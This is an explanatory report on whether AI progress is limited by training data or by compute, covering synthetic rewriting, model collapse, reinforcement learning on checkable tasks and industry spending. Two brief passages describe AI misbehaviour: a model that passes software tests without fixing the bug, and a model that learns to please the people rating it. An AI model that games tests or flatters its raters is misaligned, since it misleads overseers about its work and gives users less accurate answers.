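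The best share of rewritten text depends on how researchers measure success. Kang and colleagues measured loss on varied text and found that about 30% was best. Niklaus and colleagues used question-based tests, which resemble the rewritten formats, and got their best results with 60% to 80%.

Using a larger model to rewrite text doesn't reliably produce better training data. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain. Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit beyond 1 billion parameters.

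A model that follows rewriting instructions more closely can produce worse training data. When Niklaus and colleagues asked models for mathematics problems, one followed the format perfectly but began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with the same word. Another included a complete solution only 68% of the time, but its more varied output was better for training.

Rewriting text takes little compute when the model doing it is small. Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs could rewrite 30 trillion tokens in about nine hours, which would match the size of the largest disclosed training sets of 2026. Training on the rewritten tokens would still take as much compute as training on any other 30 trillion tokens.

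### Whether rewriting creates new data

A weakness of most of these experiments is that the rewriter had already trained on far more text than the new model, so its paraphrases could pass on knowledge that wasn't in the original text. A frontier developer can't count on this, because it wants to build a model better than any that exists.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested both situations. In the first, they had plenty of web text and an outside rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters. They fitted a scaling law that includes the cost of rewriting:

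total compute = 6 × N × D + 4 × N_r × R × D

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, here for the new model. N_r is the rewriter's number of parameters, and R is now the share of rewritten text. The rewriter uses two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes.

The law predicted that the best share of rewritten text would rise from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. Roberts and colleagues then trained models at the larger budget with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewritten text. The model with 32% predicted varied text best, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast. That model had 22 billion parameters, more than the rewriter, so rewriting took less than 2% of the compute. A rewriter of the same size would have added about 21%.

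The new model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than its rewriter did, using only a tenth of the training compute. A rewriter's ability therefore does not strictly limit the new model's. For mathematics and code, however, the law's optimal share of rewritten text rose to 100%, probably because the rewriter had trained on better material in those subjects than the web text contained. Much of the apparently new data in these fields was knowledge from the rewriter's own training set.

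In the second situation, they had only 5 billion tokens of web text. The rewriter was the same size as the new model and had been pretrained on the same text, so its rewrites could contain little information from other sources. Adding them still gave better results than the best run on the original text alone, for every model size tested up to 3 billion parameters. This is the best evidence that rewriting can make a fixed collection of text more useful for training.

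The result seems to contradict Qin and colleagues, who extrapolate that paraphrasing becomes ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. Most of the disagreement comes from how much text the models had. Under Qin and colleagues' formula for the value of a derived token, paraphrases can add the equivalent of up to 3.9 times the original text when a 3-billion-parameter model has 5 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. The limit falls to about 3% of the original text for a 7-billion-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter. Rewriting would then help most when a model is very short of text, which describes mathematics at Microsoft better than general web pages.

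How developers arrange the rewrites matters too. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model. Adding 32 paraphrases of each document helped as much as having 1.48 times as much original text, and further paraphrases would probably have added little. Joining the paraphrases and the original into one long document raised the factor to 1.64. Splitting the original and inserting explanations of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80. If that factor held for frontier models, developers would run out of text about eight months later than they otherwise would.

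*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its method produced 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition for a 400-million-parameter model. This test also involved a severe data shortage, since the model had only a tenth of the text recommended for its size.

Developers already rewrite text on a much larger scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-trillion-token collection for a model with 400 billion parameters. It includes about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text and 800 billion of synthetic code. The report attributes the model's results to the selection and rewriting of data as a whole, so the contribution of rewriting alone is unknown. The project does show that a developer can produce trillions of tokens of rewritten text and train a working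 model on them.

### Model collapse

Training on model output can also make models worse, a decline researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and used it to generate a dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the cycle. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

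Models trained on other models' output degrade partly because every sample leaves something out. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and a model reproduces this proportion perfectly. If it generates a thousand documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, the next model can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain. Errors that a model introduces also accumulate, because later models learn them along with accurate information.

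The decline is worst when each generation's output replaces the earlier data. Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping just 10% of the original text in each round made it much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens if developers keep all the earlier data and add the new output to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. When the data accumulates, each round's output is a smaller share of the total, and the error can never exceed the following multiple of its original size:

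1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The dataset has to grow every round for this to work, so the protection takes extra compute.

Some researchers claim that even 1% synthetic data can hold a model back. Kang and colleagues found no such harm from rewritten web pages. Their model-written textbooks did increase loss in many subjects, especially when the dataset was small, as the theory predicts. Rewriting probably does less harm because a rewritten page stays tied to a human original, while a textbook written from an outline depends on what the model has already learned. But they tested only one round, so their results don't show whether rewriting stays safe when each generation of models rewrites text for the next.

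Keeping human text in the training set limits the damage, but bad output still gets in. If a computer can check each answer, a developer can discard the wrong answers before training or train the model to avoid them.

### From one task to an updated model

For a question such as "How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5, but not by both?", the training set needs only the question and the correct answer, 401, not a worked solution.

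DeepSeek used a method of this kind to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model it described in 2025. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each question, and a program compares each final answer with the stored one. Suppose that four attempts end with 401 and the other twelve are wrong, some of them giving 467 because they include the multiples of 15. Correct attempts score 1 and the others 0, so the average score is 0.25. The program then calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the group:

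advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation here is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. It limits the size of each change to keep the model stable.

Repeating this cycle raised R1-Zero's score on a difficult American high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, or about 333,000 questions if none repeated. At a kilobyte each, the questions would take up about a third of a gigabyte.

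The model generated about 5.3 million attempts at those questions. If the attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, they totaled about 43 billion tokens, or 170 GB. The model therefore produced nearly all the training text, and DeepSeek had to supply only the questions and a way to check the answers.

A model also learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, because every score then equals the average. As the model improves, it gets more questions right on every attempt, and the developer needs harder ones. The supply of useful data therefore depends on the number of checkable tasks of suitable difficulty, whatever their size in bytes.

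Reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong scores uses a lot of compute for the information it provides. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token it predicts, but a right-or-wrong score gives at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. Developers therefore usually pretrain a model first, so that some of its attempts succeed.

### Mathematics as the most favourable case

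A proof checker is an even better source of scores than a list of answers because it tests every step. Google DeepMind used one called Lean to train AlphaProof. To get more training material from a limited supply of problems, it used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into roughly 80 million formal statements, according to its published account. Translation errors did little harm, since the system can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. At 300 bytes each, the statements would fit in 24 GB, but the main stage of reinforcement learning took the equivalent of one of Google's AI chips running for about 80,000 days.

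For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on them before trying the original again. This took days for a single Olympiad problem.

In January 2026, a similar system, Harmonic's proof-writing Aristotle, contributed to new mathematics by helping to solve a problem posed by Paul Erdős about when one product of factorials divides another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an argument, and Aristotle produced a complete proof that Lean accepted. Harmonic has described how it trained Aristotle by reinforcement learning on the results of searches for Lean proofs. OpenAI has not described GPT-5.2 Pro's training in comparable detail, so the documented method explains the Lean proof better than it explains the original argument.

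AI systems have since solved much more famous problems. The Erdős case is useful because at least part of the training is public and the problem had been in print for decades. To solve it, the systems needed existing mathematics, enough compute to try many approaches, and a reliable way to reject the wrong ones, but no new measurements of the world.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Neither synthetic data nor reinforcement learning can supply a fact that is missing from the data and that a model can't work out, such as yesterday's wheat price or whether a new drug damages the liver. If a model that rewrites text into synthetic data includes such a fact, either someone collected it for that model's own training or the model made it up.

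*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained only on SYNTH, a synthetic dataset generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The models had the best factual accuracy in their size classes, with far fewer training tokens. But when asked about people or things those articles didn't cover, one of the models declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but the high rate also shows how much the articles left out.

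Wide coverage seems to matter for other abilities too. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a 2025 release of SYNTH, it scored 10.0 on their tests, the second-lowest result among eight datasets. The model trained on the best web dataset scored 13.8.

Facts missing from training data may take up little space. A clinical trial that makes 100 measurements on each of 1,000 patients produces 100,000 numbers, or less than a megabyte. Such a trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and neither rewriting existing data nor reinforcement learning would replace it.

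### Fields without a cheap check

Reinforcement learning also slows down when a check takes a long time. The times in this table are rough.

| Task | Check | Time for one result |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem in Lean | Proof checker | Seconds |
| Fix a software fault | Automatic tests | Minutes |
| Design a protein that binds to a target | Laboratory test | Days or weeks |
| Choose a treatment for a disease | Clinical trial | Years |
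| Choose a strategy for a company | Later profits | Years, with many other causes |

R1-Zero needed 5.3 million checks. At $10 each, that many laboratory tests would cost $53 million, before counting the time they take.

A check that is easy to run can also be wrong. Software tests cover only the cases the programmers thought of, and a model can pass them by producing the expected outputs without fixing the bug. Training then rewards the model even though the bug remains.

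A developer can train another model as the checker. DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which Lean can't read. Experts graded a set of proofs, and DeepSeek used their grades to train a grading model. It then trained another model to judge whether the faults the grading model reported were real. The resulting system, DeepSeekMath-V2, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

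This extends reinforcement learning to more tasks, but the grader still needs reliable human judgements to learn from. Mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct, while people who judge a novel or a foreign policy often disagree. A model trained against their ratings may learn to please them, as happened when OpenAI used ChatGPT users' ratings. Skills from mathematics and programming may carry over to such fields, but developers cannot measure how much as easily as they can test the original skills.

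### What raw streams could add

Both methods make raw streams less valuable as a source of additional text. A developer who wants more tokens can rewrite good pages it already owns, and may get some use from rewriting bad ones. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages, and the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Microsoft left trillions of tokens of ordinary web text unused, so developers already have plenty of material to try rewriting.

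Better selection is another alternative to collecting more data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public datasets and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in datasets was equivalent to 12 times as much compute, while the improvement in models was equivalent to 3.7 times as much. The newer datasets used much broader crawls as well as better filtering, so some of the gain came from having more to choose from. Patel and Han warn that large models may depend less on careful selection, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

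Data streams remain valuable when they contain new facts or tasks. When a programmer fixes a bug and adds a test for it, an AI developer can give a model the old version of the program, ask for a fix and check it with the new test. Recent fixes make especially good tasks because the model can't have memorised the answers. A million such tasks at 10 MB each would take up 10 TB, one hundred-thousandth of an exabyte.

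Streams can also be used to check answers that no program could check, such as a model's forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand or of the result of a vote. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since unlikely events sometimes happen, so the developer needs many questions. Ten million questions a day, at a kilobyte each, would total 10 GB. The developer might have to search a much larger stream to find the questions and their answers, but the model wouldn't have to train on the rest of it.

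## The dispute over which input is scarcest

AI developers buy both data and chips, and well-informed people disagree about which is scarcer. A stream of new data could help only if developers are short of data and the stream contains the kind they lack.

### The case that data binds

Will Depue's July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data* argues that data has become the binding constraint. Depue, who has worked as a researcher at OpenAI, calls the internet a one-time subsidy. People spent decades putting books, papers and discussions online for their own reasons, and AI developers could then collect them almost free. Developers now have far more chips, but people don't write good new text fast enough to keep up.

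Depue's essay estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text. Villalobos and colleagues, who forecast that text would run out in 2028, reached the 300 trillion figure only by counting repeated passes over about 100 trillion fresh tokens, so the supply is tighter than the essay suggests. Reinforcement learning let developers also train on mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers, but Depue thinks they are quickly using up the hard ones.

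The essay's main concern, however, is work that never reached the web. Depue observes that models are weakest where the relevant data is private, expensive or unrecorded. On this view, models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if developers had equally good training material. Depue also credits targeted data collection for OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity.

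Comparing fields can't separate the possible causes of this pattern. Programming has an enormous public record, but it also has automatic tests, which make reinforcement learning much easier. An accountant's judgement about whether a customer will pay has neither. AI companies have also put a lot of effort into programming, partly because they use the results themselves.

Depue expects missing data to become more valuable as models improve, because one unreliable step can spoil a whole job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step job without a mistake 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 95%. A small dataset that corrects the last few mistakes could therefore justify a high price.

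Depue estimates that developers already pay data vendors about $7 billion a year, in addition to what they spend on their own data teams, and forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030. Spending would have to roughly double every year to reach that level. Mercor, a large vendor that hires contractors, many of them experts, to produce training material, is growing faster than that. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, with about 91% coming from makers of AI models. The first-half total amounts to an annual rate of $1.2 billion, well below the $2 billion that Depue repeats as a rumour, so the estimate of $7 billion for all vendors may also be high.

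### Quantity, quality and coverage

More bytes don't help with every kind of data shortage. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. The last column of the table applies these categories to raw exabyte-scale streams.

| Shortage | What the developer needs | Example | What a raw stream would add |
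|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data like the data it has | More encyclopaedia articles | Little text, since people write only terabytes a day |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of the same skills | Expert solutions to hard mathematics problems | Almost nothing without selection |
| Coverage | Knowledge and skills missing from the data | How to operate a factory's machines | Some, where devices record the skill |

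Streams have the best chance of helping with coverage, which is also what Depue thinks developers lack most. But a machine's temperature log doesn't contain the reason an operator slowed the machine down. Someone has to record what the operator saw and did, and preferably what happened afterwards.

Forethought suggests collecting this kind of data by having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would produce about 300 years of experience per job. If each person worked 160 hours a month and produced two videos at 4 megabits a second each, the recordings would take up about 2.3 PB per job, or 2.3 EB for a thousand jobs.

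A useful dataset could therefore reach exabyte scale. At the Gemini rate of 300 tokens per second of video, a trillion-parameter model could train on all of it once with about nine times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, which will be possible in a year or two if training compute keeps growing at its current rate. The hard part would be persuading a million workers and their employers to take part. The recordings would not need to arrive in real time, since most jobs change little in four months. Forethought is also describing future systems that learn from about as few examples as people do, and today's models might need far more.

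### The case that compute binds

Developers who lack training data for accounting may also be unable to get enough chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the output the world's chips could produce with the output people want. To estimate supply, it assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, run one open model, Kimi K2.6. This model has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

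A chip answers a request in two stages. It first processes all the input tokens together, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast it does arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which depends mainly on memory speed because the chip rereads the model's weights and the stored results from the input at each step. Epoch AI calculated both speeds from the chips' specifications, then corrected them using 111 measured runs of a nearly identical model. The chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

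On these assumptions, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, which long programming sessions can reach, they could generate only 500 million a second. The growing use of AI agents therefore increases the need for chips even if the amount of text generated stays the same.

Demand is harder to estimate. The number of tokens that Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, as has the total for all providers, while supply for a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand relative to supply nearly triples each year, so a threefold surplus of capacity would last about a year. Epoch AI also estimated that if all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or some engineers at Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output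 tokens a second, which could exceed the supply for the longest requests.

These comparisons are rough. The token counts combine input with output and small models with large ones, and companies have changed their prices. Epoch AI found enough capacity for all the tokens that providers were processing, as long as requests were short or medium-length. Capacity for agents has also grown faster than the earlier estimate implied, though less than half as much as token use. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that agent capacity had increased 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power.

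The market gives more direct evidence of a shortage of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Prices would normally fall as chips improve, since a dollar spent on new AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic limited its customers' use at busy times. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capital spending by $5 billion in October because its suppliers could not deliver all the computing capacity it wanted on time.

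Most of this evidence concerns running models rather than training them. But developers can use many of the same chips for both, so they give up sales when they use those chips for training. A shortage of chips for customers therefore also makes training more expensive. It doesn't follow that another thousand chips would improve the next model more than another dataset would.

### Comparing the growth rates

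| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Tokens processed by models in use | About 10-fold |
| Compute for the largest training runs | 5-fold |
| Total capacity of the world's AI chips | 3.3-fold |
| Capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Size of training datasets, 2010 to 2024 | 2.4-fold |
| All data generated, in IDC's forecast | 1.25-fold |
| Text on the public web | At most 1.1-fold |

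The figure for total chip capacity is Epoch AI's estimate for the years since 2022. It is higher than the growth in quarterly sales partly because the total started small compared with each year's sales.

Compute is growing much faster than the supply of data on every measure in the table. This supports Depue's view that text will become relatively scarcer, because the optimal dataset size for a training run grows with the square root of its compute, or about 2.2-fold a year. It also weakens the argument that AI is failing to keep up with new data, since developers could process a larger share of that data each year.

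Frontier developers can't increase their compute faster than the rest of the industry for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year. Since that spending would start from about $1 trillion a year, this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

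If training compute grew more slowly, developers would take longer to run out of text, but only because chips were scarcer. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, the dataset size that makes the best use of it would grow only 1.6-fold a year.

### What spending can show

Companies spend far more on computing than on data. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital expenditure by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, will be $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion for 2026, up from $241 billion in 2024. Fitzgerald adds up company forecasts for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone and gets a total of $720 billion to $740 billion.

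The projected $770 billion is 110 times Depue's estimate for data vendors, but the two amounts aren't directly comparable. As Goldman Sachs points out, not all of the hyperscalers' capital spending is for AI, and the total leaves out private companies and firms outside the United States. Much of the capacity also serves customers or runs recommendation systems.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter. Together that is about 13 times the $7 billion for data. The $7 billion includes spending by other developers, which makes the ratio too low for these two companies. But it leaves out the companies' own data teams, and the compute figures include the cost of serving users, both of which make the ratio too high.

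Even an exact ratio of spending wouldn't show which input was scarcer, because spending depends on an input's price as well as on how much of it a buyer needs. A household may spend a hundred times as much on rent as on water, but it would miss the water sooner. The web text used to train early language models cost developers almost nothing, but they could not have built the models without it.

If a developer divides its budget well, the last dollar it spends on data improves its models as much as the last dollar it spends on chips. Otherwise it could do better by moving money from one to the other. Those last dollars can be equally valuable even if the developer spends far more in total on one than on the other. Low spending on data could mean that developers already have enough, or that they can't find anyone willing to sell what they need.

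Price changes are more informative. The 30% rise in GPU rental prices suggests that demand grew faster than supply, although one price over a few months is limited evidence. Training data has no comparable public price index. Mercor's growing revenue shows that developers are buying more expert work, but not whether that work is becoming harder to get.

Depue's forecast will provide a partial test. The essay says developers should invest equally in data and compute. But even $100 billion for data in 2030 would be only about 8% of the $1.2 trillion that Vanguard shows for hyperscaler spending that year. An increase from 1% to 8% would still suggest that data had become a more important limit. If data spending stayed near 1%, the forecast would look wrong, unless data owners were refusing to sell.

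The kind of data developers buy is better evidence about the need for real-time streams than the amount they spend. Depue says the market is moving from unskilled labelling towards expert work and realistic tasks for agents. These purchases improve the quality and coverage of data, and no language model developer is known to be buying exabytes of sensor readings.

Spending on chips also depends on forecasts that could be wrong. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026), but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026). By Fitzgerald's count, the four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion. They clearly expect to need the chips, but they may have overestimated what customers will pay for.

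### Better data and more data

Patel and Han's experiment of September 2026 helps separate the value of better data from that of more data. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in datasets from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, compared with 3.7 times for the improvement in training recipes. A recipe covers the design of the network and the method for adjusting its parameters. The oldest recipe and dataset pair was GPT-2's recipe with OpenWebText, and the newest was OLMo 2's recipe with UltraFineWeb.

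Patel and Han trained a model for each of the 49 combinations of the seven recipes and seven datasets, all at one compute budget. They also trained models at other budgets, up to 10^19 FLOP, to find out how much compute each recipe or dataset needed to reach a given score. Because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

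The number of tokens each model trained on probably contributed little to the 12-fold gain. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the oldest dataset, already contained about 9 billion, so a model could complete the run without repeating any text. The newer datasets helped because their tokens were better suited to the tests.

Models trained on the Pile did worse than models trained on OpenWebText, even though the Pile was much larger and combined 22 sources, including patents, legal opinions and medical papers. Patel and Han think that much of the Pile's specialised text didn't help with questions in general English. They expect the Pile to do better in larger training runs, for which OpenWebText would be too small.

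Size did matter indirectly, because a larger pool of pages allowed better selection. OpenWebText contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, whereas newer datasets drew on the wider web, using classifiers trained to predict which pages would improve a model. An exabyte of device data would enlarge the pool further, but most of the added material would have little to do with questions like these.

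Patel and Han doubt that their result applies fully to frontier models. Mediocre text harms large models less than small ones, and large models need so many tokens that strict filtering could force them to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. Quantity would then matter more than it did in their experiment. The experiment probably also understates the value of improvements in model design, since many of these made it possible to train large models on many chips without instability, which is rarely a problem in small runs.

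If the 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gains were independent, combining them would be equivalent to using 44 times as much compute. But Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Either better data and better recipes partly substitute for each other, or the tests don't measure the gains precisely. The experiment is good evidence that choosing data well has been valuable, but the exact ratio between the two gains is less reliable.

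The experiment covered only pretraining and left out synthetic data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion and extended it to reinforcement learning, which began to work for language models partly because better pretraining data had made them good enough to succeed at some tasks. Beren also saw signs that new model designs and training algorithms were starting to contribute more.

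### Whether AI research can outgrow the shortage

If AI systems take over AI research, they might find ways to learn from much less data. Forethought examines whether data shortages would prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without a large increase in chips.

Forethought accepts that shortages of data, in both quantity and quality, already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. These shortages could also delay AI in matching human researchers, because public data includes plenty of code but few examples of good judgement about which experiment to run next. Once AI matches them, it would need less additional data, since better software lets it reach the same ability with less data and compute. Researchers can also use the same dataset for many experiments.

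Data quality would be a larger problem. Developers now improve their data mainly by filtering human writing or paying experts, and neither method works as well once models are better than the experts. AI systems would then have to create better examples themselves, by spending longer on each problem or by designing tasks whose answers they can check.

New research methods would have little training data about them. Current models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs as well as from the original paper. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and the system might at first work less well with its own invention than with the transformer. Generating enough examples to train the system on the new design would take time and compute.

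Forethought argues that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. Forethought thinks data shortages are unlikely to more than double the length of the whole process.

This conclusion depends on the slowdown staying roughly constant. If good data became harder to make at every step, so that the first advance took 1.5 times as long, the second three times and the third six times, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Patel and Han's result makes this a serious possibility. If most past gains in efficiency came from better data, anyone who extrapolates those gains is assuming that data will keep improving as easily as before. But Patel and Han also report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI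 safety researcher, suggested automated researchers might be good at improving data, because they could keep training small models on different datasets and comparing the results.

Forethought expects data shortages only to slow a software intelligence explosion, but writes that a limit on training compute "could very plausibly block" one. Some software improvements work only when developers train larger models, so progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing.

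### Facts that efficiency cannot supply

An AI system that excelled at AI research would still have to learn other jobs. Forethought expects it to do so quickly because the research would probably have produced a method that needs no more examples than people do. Methods often work well outside their original field, as the transformer did when it spread from text to images and sound. People can also learn accounting, although human learning evolved long before accounting existed. With such a method, Forethought guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

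No such method exists yet, and Forethought admits it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved so far. Depue considers such progress too slow and unpredictable to rely on. Depue's stronger objection is that even unlimited efficiency "can't replace data that just doesn't exist".

Greater efficiency reduces the number of examples a model needs to learn each fact, but never to zero. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists check one supplier's deliveries twice because they know its labels are unreliable, but have never written this down. Today's models might need many examples to learn the habit, and a perfectly efficient model might need a single conversation with a pharmacist, but neither could work it out from medical textbooks.

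Forethought doesn't deny this, and its plan to record people at work is meant to collect such knowledge. It disagrees with Depue mainly about how much data AI will need and how long collecting it will take. If Forethought is right about efficiency, developers will need much less data for each job. On Depue's view, they will need to collect more, but from particular workplaces and experts that most device streams don't cover.

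Companies may refuse to share what they know, because an AI developer could use it to help their competitors. Forethought thinks developers could offer very high prices, or train a separate model that only the company can use. A reader of Depue's essay proposed models that learn on the job inside the company and send nothing back to the developer. The data would then never join a shared stream, and the models would have to learn continually, which current language models mostly cannot do.
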